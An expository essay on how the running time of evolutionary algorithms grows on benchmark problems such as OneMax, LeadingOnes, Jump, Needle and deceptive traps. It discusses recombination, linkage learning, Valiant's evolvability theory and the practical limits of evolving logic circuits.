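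The simple sum is slightly too high, because a lucky mutation sometimes skips a level. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) derives a much more precise formula, whose main terms are e*n* ln *n* − 1.9*n*. It gives about 1,070 evaluations for 100 bits and 16,900 for 1,000 bits, so a string ten times as long takes about sixteen times as many evaluations. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) gives a bound showing that an individual run on 1,000 bits has at most one chance in a thousand of taking more than twice e*n* ln *n* evaluations.

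The search is also fast when some bits matter more than others. In the BinVal problem, the score is the string read as a binary number, so the first bit outweighs all the others together. The (1+1) EA still needs only e*n* ln *n* evaluations plus a term proportional to *n*. *Improved Runtime Bound for the (μ+1)-EA on BinVal* (Belder, Lengler and Ravi, 2026) credits Carsten Witt with proving this for every score that adds up positive weights. The search stays fast because each bit's contribution to the score doesn't depend on the other bits.

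### When the order matters

The LeadingOnes problem removes that independence. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, so 11101111 scores 3. A parent with *i* leading ones improves only if the mutation flips the first zero and leaves the *i* bits before it unchanged. This happens with probability (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*)^*i*, so the expected wait is between *n* and e*n* evaluations at every level.

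The bits after the first zero have never affected the score, so they are still random. When the first zero flips, there is a 50% chance that the next bit is already a one, and the parent then passes that level without further evaluations. Only about half of the *n* levels therefore require evaluations, at an average of about 1.72*n* each, and the total is about 0.86*n*². *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (Doerr and Kötzing, 2021) turns this argument into an exact formula, which gives 8,570 evaluations for 100 bits and 859,000 for 1,000.

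A better mutation rate helps only a little. According to *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023), the best fixed rate is about 1.59/*n*, which lowers the total number of trials to 0.77*n*². Varying the rate optimally during the run lowers it to 0.68*n*². The growth stays quadratic in every case because only one bit at a time can raise the score. An engineer would face the same limit with a chain of components where nobody can test the fourth until the first three work.

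### Crossing a gap

In both of these problems, flipping a single bit can always improve the score. In the Jump problem, the score rises with the number of ones until *k* zeros are left. It then drops sharply and keeps falling as more ones are added, but the string of all ones has the highest score.

The (1+1) EA reaches the edge of this gap about as quickly as it solves OneMax. From there it has to flip all *k* remaining zeros in one mutation, because selection rejects every child that lands in the gap. The *k* zeros flip together with probability 1/*n*^*k*, and the other bits stay unchanged with probability at least 1/e, so the average wait is at most e*n*^*k* evaluations. For a gap of three bits, that limit is 2.7 million evaluations when *n* is 100 and 2.7 billion when *n* is 1,000. Doerr and Kötzing show that practically every run has to make this jump, because the chance of avoiding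 it shrinks like 2^(−*n*), whatever the width of the gap.

Larger mutations can reduce the number of trials needed to cross wide gaps. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017) proposes choosing the mutation strength at random from a distribution in which big changes are fairly common. With an eight-bit gap, this was at least 2,000 times faster than the usual mutation rate at every length tested, from 20 to 150 bits. But for a gap of fixed width *k*, the number of trials still grows roughly in proportion to *n*^*k*, according to *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020). Standard mutation-only algorithms do no better with any population size, though some algorithms with crossover do.

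The number of routes across a gap matters as much as its width. Suppose a 100-bit string has fifty zeros left and flipping *any* three of them together would raise the score. There are 19,600 ways to choose the three, and by Lehre and Oliveto's formula the number of evaluations needed falls from millions to between 50 and 140. This is encouraging for circuits, since many different circuits can do the same job. Crossing a gap takes many evaluations when few routes remain, which in these examples happens near the end of the search.

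### A single hidden target

In the hardest of the four problems, called Needle after the needle in a haystack, one string scores 1 and all the others score 0. Each wrong guess rules out one string and gives no hint about the rest, so the best method is to try the strings in some order without repeating any. This takes 2^(*n*−1) + ½ evaluations on average, or about half the strings. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that no algorithm that sees only scores can do better, including hill climbers, evolutionary algorithms and ant colony algorithms.

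| Problem | Growth | *n* = 100 | *n* = 1,000 | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | e*n* ln *n* | 1,070 | 16,900 | Each bit earns credit, in any order |
| LeadingOnes | 0.86*n*² | 8,570 | 859,000 | Only one bit at a time can earn credit |
| Jump, gap of 3 | e*n*³ | 2.7 million | 2.7 billion | Three bits must change together |
| Jump, gap of 10 | e*n*^10 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 2.7 × 10^30 | Ten bits must change together |
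| Needle | 2^(*n*−1) | 6 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^300 | All wrong strings score the same |

The first four rows are averages for the (1+1) EA, and the last is the minimum for any algorithm. The times in the Jump rows grow polynomially only because the gap stays the same width as the string gets longer. If the gap were always a tenth of the string's length, the time would grow faster than exponentially.

At Thompson's five seconds per evaluation, the 1,000-bit problems would take about a day for OneMax, fifty days for LeadingOnes and 430 years for the three-bit gap. His own search over 1,800 bits took about 205,000 evaluations to reach a perfect circuit. That is between the 33,000 evaluations the formulas give for OneMax at that length and the 2.8 million they give for LeadingOnes. We can conclude little from this comparison, because most of his bits turned out not to matter and he would have accepted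 any circuit that worked.

Selection can also do worse than guessing. In the deceptive eight-bit example, a (1+1) EA that has climbed to 00000000 must flip all eight bits at once to reach the best string, which takes an average of 8^8, or about 17 million, evaluations. Trying the 256 strings one by one takes about 129 on average. Lehre and Oliveto give *n*^*n* as the worst-case average for the (1+1) EA on any *n*-bit problem, and deceptive problems like this one reach it.

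### An AND and an exclusive OR

Bit strings with a made-up score are very different from circuits. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris, June 2026) is the first runtime analysis of Cartesian genetic programming (CGP) on Boolean functions. Its algorithm keeps one program and makes one mutated child at a time. A mutation changes random parts of the program until it has changed something connected to the output. The score is the number of rows the program gets wrong in the complete truth table, which has 2^*n* rows for *n* inputs, so a lower score is better.

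They gave the algorithm two tasks. One was to combine *n* inputs with AND, which outputs 1 only when every input is 1. The other was to combine them with exclusive OR (XOR), which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. For each task they supplied only the right kind of gate, so the algorithm only had to find the wiring. The next table shows the scores for four inputs.

| Inputs included | Wrong rows for AND | Wrong rows for XOR |
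|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

For AND, each added input cuts the number of errors by at least half, so the search can improve step by step, as in OneMax. Dang and colleagues prove that with *n* inputs and *D* gates, the expected number of evaluations is at most of order *nD*⁴, or *n*⁵ if the number of gates is proportional to the number of inputs. The bound rises to *nD*⁵ if the algorithm rejects children that are only as good as their parent. Sometimes every connected gate is fully occupied, leaving nowhere to attach the missing input. A neutral mutation can then bring a redundant gate into the circuit, which frees a connection for a later mutation to use. An algorithm that rejects ties has to make the whole change at once.

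The experiments show the same effect. With as many gates as inputs and ties accepted, all thirty runs on 15 inputs succeeded, after an average of 4,782 evaluations. With ties rejected, no run with more than nine inputs succeeded within a million evaluations. When ties were accepted, the average number of evaluations grew more slowly than the proven bound, increasing 37-fold from 5 inputs to 15, which is slightly faster than cubic growth.

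The complete truth table for 50 inputs has about 10^15 rows, far too many to test at every evaluation. Dang and colleagues therefore also tried random samples of rows, using only 162 rows for 50 inputs, and the evolved programs made few errors on fresh samples. A low error rate does not mean that the search has found the function, however, because a program that combines only ten of the 50 inputs is already wrong on fewer than one row in a thousand.

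For XOR, every wrong program fails on exactly half of the rows. Leaving out one input makes no difference when that input is 0 and reverses the answer when it is 1, and each happens half the time. A program that includes 99 of 100 inputs therefore scores the same as a program that includes only one. Scores can't guide the search toward the correct program, even though the problem looks like ordinary circuit design.

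With nothing to select, the search moves at random. An XOR program is correct only if every input reaches the output an odd number of times. When most inputs already do, a random rewiring is more likely to spoil one of those than to repair one of the others. Dang and colleagues prove that the algorithm almost certainly fails unless it has exponentially many evaluations. The proof covers circuits with few spare gates, where gates outnumber inputs by at most about one per cent. It does not cover other kinds of gates, because with those, wrong programs can have different scores. But experimenters have also had great trouble evolving XOR circuits, which engineers call parity circuits, with other gates.

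### Why a designer finds it easy

A designer can build the XOR of 100 inputs in a minute with a chain of 99 gates. The first gate combines two inputs, and each later gate combines the previous result with one more input. The designer knows that XOR outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, for any number of inputs, and so knows what each stage should compute and can check it before adding the next. The fitness function compares the output only with the XOR of all 100 inputs, so none of the first 98 stages improves the score.

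A better fitness function could reward the XOR of the first two inputs, then of the first three, and so on, which would make the task resemble LeadingOnes. But whoever writes that function has already worked out the chain of gates. This is the objection Toffoli raised, and a theorem now supports one instance of it.

In other cases the scores contain enough information, but blind mutation doesn't use it. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) describes a problem in which items lie on a ring in a hidden order. The task is to select as many items as possible without selecting two neighbours, and the best answer is every second item. Selections that contain neighbours form a trap, and the (1+1) EA needs exponential time. A language model that was given the problem's definition, but not the hidden order, designed a different method. It selects two items at a time and uses the score to determine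 whether they are neighbours. Once it has traced the whole ring, it submits every second item. This takes about *n*² evaluations, and the proof assistant Lean checked the proof of this bound.

The exponential time on the ring is therefore due to the particular algorithm, and a better one avoids it. But using the scores more cleverly can't help when the target is hidden or when XOR is scored by its total errors.

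### Valiant's theory of evolvability

The CGP theorem covers one encoding and one kind of mutation, so it leaves open whether a better choice of either would make the search succeed. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had largely answered this question in his 2009 paper *Evolvability*. Valiant treats an organism as a function that turns circumstances into responses, and assumes that an ideal function gives the best response to each circumstance. An organism's performance is its average agreement with the ideal over the circumstances it meets. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants. Selection estimates each mutant's performance from a limited number of experiences, then picks one that is clearly better than its parent or, if there is none, one that is about as good.

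A class of functions is evolvable if some encoding and some mutation method bring the organism close to the ideal function, whichever member of the class that is, in a number of generations that grows polynomially with problem size. Mutation may use any randomised procedure that runs in polynomial time. When all combinations of inputs are equally likely, ANDs of unknown sets of inputs are evolvable, but XORs of unknown sets are not, whatever the encoding.

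Dang and colleagues chose XOR partly because it is still learnable in another well-known sense, also due to Valiant, in which the learner sees individual examples. Suppose the XOR depends on an unknown subset of 20 inputs, so there are about a million possible subsets. Each example, with its correct output, gives an equation about which inputs belong to the subset. A little over twenty random examples are usually enough to identify it, and the equations can be solved with school algebra applied to even and odd numbers. Selection uses only a candidate's total score over many examples. With XOR, every wrong candidate has the same total, so selection discards the information needed to find the right subset.

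The theory doesn't rule out evolving the XOR of a particular set of inputs. If the ideal function is known in advance, the programmer can start with it, which is why the definition requires success on every function in a class. The theory also assumes that the ideal is fixed and that the only feedback is overall performance. Most importantly, it doesn't settle whether intelligence is evolvable, because animals get by without the exact XOR of a hundred inputs, and nobody knows what class of functions intelligence would require.

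### What faster computing cannot change

Many proofs that a problem is hard start from an assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. 3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables.

The results on evolutionary search hold whether the hypothesis is true or false, because they count trials and not computing time. An algorithm for 3-SAT can read the conditions and spends its time on computation, while a black-box algorithm has only the scores of the candidates it has tried. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, illustrates the difference with the notoriously hard problem of finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. For 100 points, a black-box algorithm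 can use 4,950 evaluations to check every pair for a connection, calculate the answer offline, and submit it as evaluation 4,951. The calculation may take exponential time, but it does not count as an evaluation.

A faster method for such calculations would shorten the offline work, but it would not reduce the number of evaluations needed to find a hidden target, because that number follows from how little information each score provides. The waits on LeadingOnes and Jump also don't depend on any conjecture about computing, since they come from the probabilities of particular mutations. An algorithm can beat the bound on hidden targets only if it has information besides scores, such as a description of the problem or a design that already works.

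### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready showed that any two search algorithms that never try the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible fitness functions. People often cite this result, the no-free-lunch theorem, as proof that evolutionary algorithms are no better than random guessing, but it applies only to that average.

For example, there are four strings of two bits, and if each scores either 0 or 1, there are sixteen possible fitness functions. If an algorithm tries 00 first and it scores 1, eight of those functions remain possible. The neighbour 01 scores 1 in four of the eight, and the more distant string 11 also scores 1 in four. Trying a string near a good one is therefore no better, on average, than trying one further away, because the average includes every function in which neighbouring strings have unrelated or opposite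 scores.

Evolution has no advantage that holds for all problems. It beats guessing only when the encoding, the mutations and the fitness function suit one another, and usually a person has arranged that. This is a useful answer to de Garis's argument for "complexity independence", in which he took a rising score for granted.

The theorem doesn't show that evolution fails on the problems people care about. Nearly all possible fitness functions on 100 bits are random lists of 2^100 scores, with no rule shorter than the list. Engineers will never face such functions. Real problems usually have some regularity; for example, a circuit with one altered gate often behaves much like the original. The theorem also doesn't show that search is hard in general. If scores are only 0 or 1 and every function is equally likely, half of all candidates score 1, and any algorithm finds one in about two tries.

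### Measurements on small programs

There is little theory on which landscapes real tasks have. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Running-time Analysis of (μ+λ) Evolutionary Combinatorial Optimization Based on Multiple-gain Estimation* that theoretical results for practical problems such as routing and packing remain scarce compared with those for simple test functions, particularly for algorithms with populations.

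In *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, Stimpson (2011) tried to measure scaling by evolving short programs that sort a list of numbers. Stimpson made the task harder by adding variables or by replacing convenient instructions with more primitive ones, and also counted how many random programs worked. The results, from runs with 20 programs per generation, allow a direct comparison between evolution and guessing.

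| Instructions and variables | Random programs that work | Evolution, median evaluations | Guessing, median evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient, 2 | 1 in 760 | 4,800 | 530 |
| Convenient, 10 | 1 in 43,000 | 53,000 | 30,000 |
| Convenient, 20 | 1 in 470,000 | 210,000 | 330,000 |
| Primitive, 2 | 1 in 31 million | 700,000 | 21 million |

Guessing was nine times as fast as evolution on the easiest task, but evolution was about thirty times as fast as guessing on the hardest task in the table. Stimpson found that the number of generations rose roughly as one over the square root of the fraction of programs that work. If working programs become a hundred times rarer, evolution takes about ten times as long, while guessing takes a hundred times as long.

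Stimpson also evolved systems made of several independent parts, and there the number of generations grew roughly as *n* ln *n*, as it does for OneMax. The square-root rule came from very small programs and was only approximate, since larger tasks tended to take somewhat longer than it predicts. If it held for bigger programs, and each added requirement halved the fraction of programs that work, a hundred requirements would take about 2^100 trials by guessing and about 2^50 generations by evolution. That is far fewer, but the number of generations would still grow exponentially with the number of requirements.

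## Do larger populations and recombination slow that growth?

Most of the growth rates above are for the (1+1) EA, which has neither a population nor crossover. A larger population alone does not reliably help. On OneMax, a mutation-only search that keeps μ strings needs on the order of μ*n* + *n* ln *n* evaluations, so beyond a certain point extra strings only add work. Belder and colleagues cite more extreme results in both directions. Carsten Witt found functions on which making the population a few times larger cuts the running time from exponential to polynomial. Lengler and Zou found others on which larger populations are far slower, even though changing a zero to a one always raises the score. If genetic algorithms have a general advantage, it must come mostly from recombination.

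### Holland's schema theorem

Holland explained how recombination helps in terms of schemas, which are patterns such as 11\*\*\*\*\*\*, where an asterisk stands for either 0 or 1. Every eight-bit string matches 256 schemas, because each bit can either stay or become an asterisk, so evaluating one string gives a little evidence about 256 patterns. Holland called this implicit parallelism and estimated that a population of *N* strings processes on the order of *N*³ schemas per generation. Taken at face value, this would greatly reduce the number of evaluations a search needs.

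The schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many copies of a schema the next generation will contain on average. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, states it for one-point crossover in this form:

expected copies ≥ *m* × (*f*_H / *f*_avg) × (1 − *p*_c × *d*/(*l* − 1)) × (1 − *p*_m)^*o*

Here *m* is the current number of copies, *f*_H is the average score of the strings that match the schema, and *f*_avg is the average score of the population. The strings have *l* bits, crossover happens with probability *p*_c, and each bit mutates with probability *p*_m. The order *o* is the number of fixed bits in the schema, and *d* is the distance from the first fixed bit to the last.

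Suppose 20 strings in a population of 100 match 11\*\*\*\*\*\*, another 20 match 1\*\*\*\*\*\*1, and both groups score 25 per cent above average. The crossover probability is 0.7, and the mutation probability is 0.01 per bit.

| Schema | Copies now | After selection | After crossover, at least | After mutation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11\*\*\*\*\*\* | 20 | 25 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| 1\*\*\*\*\*\*1 | 20 | 25 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

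Only one of the seven possible cuts separates the two fixed bits of the first schema, while every cut separates those of the second. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes each such cut destroys the schema and ignores new copies that crossover creates. Still, short schemas with above-average scores spread exponentially while their advantage lasts. Holland called them building blocks. According to the building-block hypothesis, a genetic algorithm works by finding these short pieces in different strings and joining them into longer, better ones.

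The theorem doesn't prove the hypothesis, because it holds equally well for problems on which genetic algorithms fail. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, applies it to the Needle problem. Suppose the population already contains the one good string. Every schema that matches it has an above-average score and spreads, as the theorem requires, but crossing the good string with others mostly produces more worthless strings. Altenberg shows that a genetic algorithm can beat random search only if high-scoring parents are more likely than other parents to have exceptionally good offspring, which depends on the problem and the encoding.

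### The Royal Road

If the building-block hypothesis is right, a problem made of building blocks should be ideal for a genetic algorithm. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) designed such a problem in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*. Each candidate solution is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of eight ones earns 8 points, and an incomplete block earns nothing. There are further bonuses for completing neighbouring pairs of blocks, each half of the string, and the whole string.

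They ran a genetic algorithm fifty times with a population of 128. It took 590 generations on average to find the best string with crossover and 1,022 without. A hill climber never found it in the equivalent of 2,000 generations. These results seemed to support the hypothesis. But when they removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, which they had intended as stepping stones, the genetic algorithm found the string faster, in 427 generations.

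The next comparison was worse for the hypothesis. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest ran each algorithm 200 times on a simpler function, R1, which gives 8 points per complete block and no bonuses.

| Algorithm | Average evaluations to solve R1 |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climber | never within 256,000 |
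| Next-ascent hill climber | never within 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill climber | 6,179 |

The winner, the random-mutation climber, flips one random bit at a time and keeps the result unless the score falls. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the two failed hill climbers move only when the score rises. On R1 a single flip raises the score only if it completes a block that already has seven ones, so these two soon restart from a new random string. Neutral mutations again make the difference, because the random-mutation climber accepts ties and can keep changing its incomplete blocks until one happens to fill up.

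The genetic algorithm was slow at least partly because of what Mitchell and her co-authors call hitchhiking. When one string completes a block, its copies take over the population within a few generations, and any zeros it has elsewhere spread with it. Other strings may have been close to completing different blocks, and the population loses that progress. The algorithm then uses 128 evaluations per generation on near-copies of one string. The bonuses in the earlier function made this worse, because a string that completed a pair took over even faster. Hitchhiking may not fully explain the slowness. *The Royal Road Not Taken* (Howard and Sheppard, 2004) notes that researchers had proposed several different explanations.

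Mitchell and colleagues also calculated how much a genetic algorithm could gain if nothing went wrong. The hill climber needs about 301 flips to complete one block of eight, but with eight blocks only one flip in eight lands in any particular block. For *N* blocks of *K* bits, the total is roughly:

2^*K* × *N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*)

For R1 they predicted 6,549 evaluations, close to the measured 6,179. They compared this with an idealised genetic algorithm that draws a new random string each time, recognises any complete block in it, and splices that block into a saved string. Each draw tests all the blocks at once, so the factor *N* disappears and R1 takes about 700 evaluations. No real algorithm can do this, because it would need to be given the blocks in advance. Recombination saves work in assembling the blocks, but the algorithm still has to find each one. Even the ideal version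 therefore keeps the factor 2^*K*, so the number of evaluations doubles with every bit added to a block.

### Crossing a gap with two parents

Crossover does much better on the Jump problem. Two parents at the edge of a three-bit gap each have three zeros. If those six zeros are all in different places, a child that takes each bit at random from either parent has a 1/2^6, or one in 64, chance of getting a one in all six. Both parents already have ones everywhere else, so about 64 crossovers can replace the billions of mutations that a 1,000-bit string would otherwise need. A gap of *k* bits takes about 4^*k* crossovers, whatever the length of the string.

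Two such parents are hard to get because selection and copying tend to fill a population with near-identical strings. Jansen and Wegener proved in 2002 that crossover helps on Jump, but only if the algorithm uses it extremely rarely. Proofs for realistic settings are recent. *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm* (Doerr, Echarghaoui, Jamal and Krejca, 2023) showed that once the algorithm's population becomes diverse, it stays diverse for a very long time. A population that grows only as ln *n* is enough to cut the time from order *n*^*k* to order *n*^(*k*−1), a reduction by a factor of about a thousand for 1,000 bits. *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound* (Opris, Lengler and Sudholt, 2024) analysed a variant with a larger population, at least proportional to *kn*. After an initial period that grows polynomially, this variant needs only on the order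 of 4^*k*/*p*_c evaluations, where *p*_c is again the crossover probability.

These results require only that the parents differ in which bits they have wrong, not that Jump has building blocks in Holland's sense. *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing* (Prügel-Bennett, 2004) found a similar advantage in experiments on a slope interrupted by a series of hurdles, where crossover did substantially better than every alternative tried. But 4^*k* still grows exponentially with the width of the gap. If the gap is a tenth of a 1,000-bit string, even two perfectly complementary parents produce the right child once in about 10^60 attempts.

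### Deceptive traps

In Jump, both parents have ones everywhere outside their few mistakes, so mixing them does little harm. Mixing can do more harm in concatenated traps, where the string is divided into separate blocks, often of five bits, and each block adds to the score according to how many ones it contains.

| Ones in the block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

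The best block is 11111, but fixing fewer than five bits to zero gives a higher average score than fixing the same bits to one. Averaged over all settings of the other four bits, a block scores 2 points with a zero in the first position and 1.375 with a one there. With four bits fixed, the averages are 3.5 points for zeros and 2.5 for ones. Short schemas with high scores therefore spread as Holland's theorem predicts, and they lead the population to 00000. *Effective linkage learning using low-order statistics and clustering* (2007) notes that every mixture of all-zero and all-one blocks except the best string is a local peak. A 100-bit string has twenty blocks, and so about a million of these peaks.

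A random block is 11111 once in 32 tries, so a moderately large population contains a good copy of every block from the start. Ordinary crossover then breaks up these good copies. If a child takes each bit at random from 11111 in one parent and 00000 in the other, it inherits the whole good block only one time in 32. One-point crossover is less likely to split a block whose bits are adjacent, but if the encoding scatters them along the string, most cuts separate them. *Scalability Problems of Simple Genetic Algorithms* finds that the range of settings in which such an algorithm converges reliably shrinks rapidly as the problem grows, unless the bits of each block are close together.

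An algorithm that swaps whole blocks avoids this. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (Qiao, 2024) gives an example with three-bit traps, where 111 scores 3, 000 scores 2, a block with one 1 scores 1 and a block with two 1s scores 0. The string 111 011 011 therefore scores 3. If the algorithm wrongly treats the first six bits as a unit, it may replace them with 000 000 from another string. This raises the score to 4, so the algorithm accepts the change and loses the good block. If it swaps each three-bit block separately, it rejects replacing 111 with 000 because that lowers the score, so it keeps a good block once it has one.

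Qiao proves that, for *m* blocks of *k* bits, this method almost always finds the best string within on the order of *m*³2^*k* evaluations, provided there are enough blocks relative to their length. The corresponding bound for the (1+1) EA is (*mk*)^*k* ln *m*, because it has to flip a whole block at once. For twenty blocks of five bits, ignoring constant factors, the bounds are about 256,000 and 30 billion evaluations. In an experiment on six four-bit traps, an ordinary genetic algorithm whose population included every good block solved the problem in only about half its runs, even with ten times the time limit.

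Qiao's proof assumes that someone specifies in advance which bits belong together. Other algorithms infer this from the population, an approach called linkage learning. After selection on five-bit traps, 00000 and 11111 are common among the survivors and mixtures are rare, so bits in the same block tend to agree while bits in different blocks don't. The Bayesian optimization algorithm (BOA) builds a statistical model of these dependencies and draws new strings from the model instead of crossing pairs of parents.

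*iBOA* (2008) reports results for an incremental version of the Bayesian optimization algorithm. The number of evaluations grew as *n*^1.69 on four-bit traps and *n*^1.43 on five-bit ones, where theory predicts about *n*^1.55. At the predicted rate, a string ten times as long takes 35 times as many evaluations, while the mutation-only bound for five-bit traps rises more than 100,000-fold. Interactions between parts matter for evolved programs too. In *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution*, both methods scaled polynomially on a problem without interactions and exponentially on a deceptive one, because neither learned which parts belonged together.

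Linkage learning is the best evidence that a better evolutionary algorithm can change the growth rate. It works here because the blocks are short, separate and contribute equally to fitness wherever they occur. The factor 2^*k* remains, so searching a block of fifty interdependent bits is still impractical. XOR is effectively one block as large as the whole problem. Thompson's tone discriminator may also have had few parts that an algorithm could swap independently, because its feedback loops were so entangled.

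### A billion variables

The largest runs in this line of work are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Goldberg, Sastry and Llorà (2007), in *Toward Routine Billion-Variable Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms*, applied an evolutionary algorithm to OneMax with more than a billion bits and random noise added to each score. The method reached full convergence at about 33 million bits, but the largest instances only had to meet a weaker stopping condition.

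They used the compact genetic algorithm, which stores each bit's probability of being 1 instead of a population. Every probability starts at one half. The algorithm draws two strings from these probabilities, scores both, and, wherever they differ, shifts the probability slightly towards the higher-scoring string's bit. This saves memory, and the work is easy to split across many processors.

The noise does make the problem harder for a hill climber. Its variance was up to a tenth of the variance in random strings' scores, which for a billion bits means typical errors of about 5,000 points. A hill climber that compares strings differing in one bit is looking for a difference of one point, so its comparisons would be little better than chance. The compact algorithm has a real advantage here because it samples broadly. Two random strings typically differ by more than 20,000 points, so it usually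 picks the better one.

But apart from the noise, the problem is still OneMax, which has no gaps or traps. The algorithm treats the bits as independent by keeping a separate probability for each, and on deceptive traps the same rule would push most of the probabilities towards zero. The runs show that an evolutionary algorithm can handle a genotype with a billion bits, but not that it can find a billion-bit design whose parts depend on one another, such as the brain de Garis had in mind.

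### Bits per generation

David MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) uses the same kind of additive problem to estimate how quickly selection can put information into a genome. The genome has *G* bits, and fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation produces twice as many children as there are parents, and only the fitter half survive.

Without recombination, all variation comes from mutation. Once most bits are good, most mutations do damage, so a higher mutation rate gives selection more variety but lowers the average fitness of the children. At the best mutation rate, the population gains roughly one good bit per generation, and reaching a perfect genome takes on the order of *G* generations.

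Recombination produces variety without that average loss. If two parents have different good bits, some children inherit more good bits than others, but the children's average equals the parents' average. The spread among children is on the order of √*G*, and keeping the better half turns much of that spread into progress. If a fraction *f* of the bits is good, MacKay's formula for the gain in one generation is about 0.62 × √(*Gf*(1 − *f*)). A random population then becomes perfect in about 2.5√*G* generations. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is 25,000 generations instead of about 100 million.

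Counting evaluations instead of generations changes the comparison. With 1,000 bits and a population of 1,000, MacKay's formula gives about 80 generations of 2,000 children each, or 160,000 evaluations. The (1+1) EA needs only 16,900, but it must run them one after another. In this example, recombination uses more evaluations in total but saves elapsed time if thousands of them can run in parallel.

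The estimate also assumes that each bit is good or bad regardless of the others. When bits interact, as in the traps, two good parents can have children much worse than either, and the √*G* rate no longer applies. Small populations also lose some good bits by chance. MacKay's figures describe what recombination can do in favourable conditions, so they can't give a general speed for evolving complex machines.

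### Faster evaluations

Graphics processors (GPUs) make it practical to score thousands of candidates at once, at least when scoring is done in software. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedups*, ran sixteen evolutionary algorithms on a 16-core processor and on a GPU, with a population of 128 and a million evaluations per run. The average speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 97 times, depending on the algorithm. One evolution strategy, which spends much of its time on large matrix calculations, went from 742 seconds to 13 on a problem with 50 variables. The algorithm that gained least spends its time sorting and comparing candidates, which is hard to split into identical parallel steps.

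Much of this depends on how the program is written. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Guided Automatic Tensorization for Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, had language models rewrite 48 algorithms for GPUs. The median speed-up was 22.6 times in tests that enlarged the population and 80.2 times in tests that increased the number of variables. The speed-up tends to grow with the workload because small problems leave most of the chip idle, but Yu and colleagues found that memory and coordination between candidates eventually become bottlenecks.

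More evaluations per second also didn't always produce better solutions. On one 200-variable problem, two algorithms made much of their progress after the first million evaluations, so a traditional test would have stopped them too early. On another, one of the same two had stalled by then and gained almost nothing from further evaluations. As before, a larger sample helps only if the algorithm can use it. When Yu and colleagues increased the population from 16 to 8,192, some algorithms improved markedly, while others barely changed or got slightly worse.

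Even the 97-fold speed-up adds fewer than seven bits to the problem size an exponential search can handle. If linkage learning scales as *n*^1.55, the same speed-up lets it solve traps about 19 times as large.

Adding processors works the same way. A thousand processors can at best cut the elapsed time by a factor of a thousand, and the total number of evaluations stays the same. On the 100-bit Needle problem, a billion processors that each score a million candidates a second would need about 20 million years on average. Each bit added to the string would double the number of processors needed to finish in the same time.

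## How large a circuit can evolution design?

Most of the growth rates above come from scoring rules that mathematicians made up. Logic circuits are a more practical test, because engineers know how to build them at any size and a computer can check whether an evolved one is right. Most experiments use combinational circuits, such as adders and multipliers, whose outputs depend only on the current inputs. The usual method is Cartesian genetic programming (CGP) with one parent and a few mutated children. A circuit's score is the number of output bits it gets right across the complete truth table.

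For about twenty years, evolved circuits stayed small. In *Bridging the Gap Between Evolvable Hardware and Industry Using Cartesian Genetic Programming*, Vasicek compares them with the benchmark circuits the chip industry uses to test design software.

| Circuits | Inputs | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Most complex evolved directly in the first two decades | about 20 | tens |
| ISCAS-85, ten industrial designs | 32 to 207 | 160 to 3,512 |
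| LGSynth93 | – | up to 24,658 |
| IWLS 2005 | – | up to 900,000 |
| Hardest circuits in a 2015 collection | more than 100 | more than a million |

By this standard, Vasicek counts a circuit as complex only if it has at least a hundred inputs and thousands of gates.

### Three obstacles

A larger circuit needs a longer genotype. CGP uses three numbers per gate, so a genotype with room for 1,600 gates has nearly 5,000 numbers. *Evolution of digital circuits* (Sekanina, 2011) gives a few thousand bits as the practical limit on genotype length.

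Each evaluation also takes longer, because the truth table doubles with every added input. It has 256 rows for a multiplier of two 4-bit numbers and 65,536 for one of two 8-bit numbers. Programmers can simulate 256 rows at once on an ordinary processor, but that offsets only eight doublings. In Sekanina's experience, evolution became impractical at about 10 inputs for multipliers and 17 for parity (XOR) circuits.

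Testing only some of the rows would be faster, but Vasicek warns that leaving out even one can easily produce a circuit that computes a different function. Random samples worked fairly well for the AND programs described earlier, where a few errors didn't matter, but a multiplier for general use has to be right for every pair of numbers.

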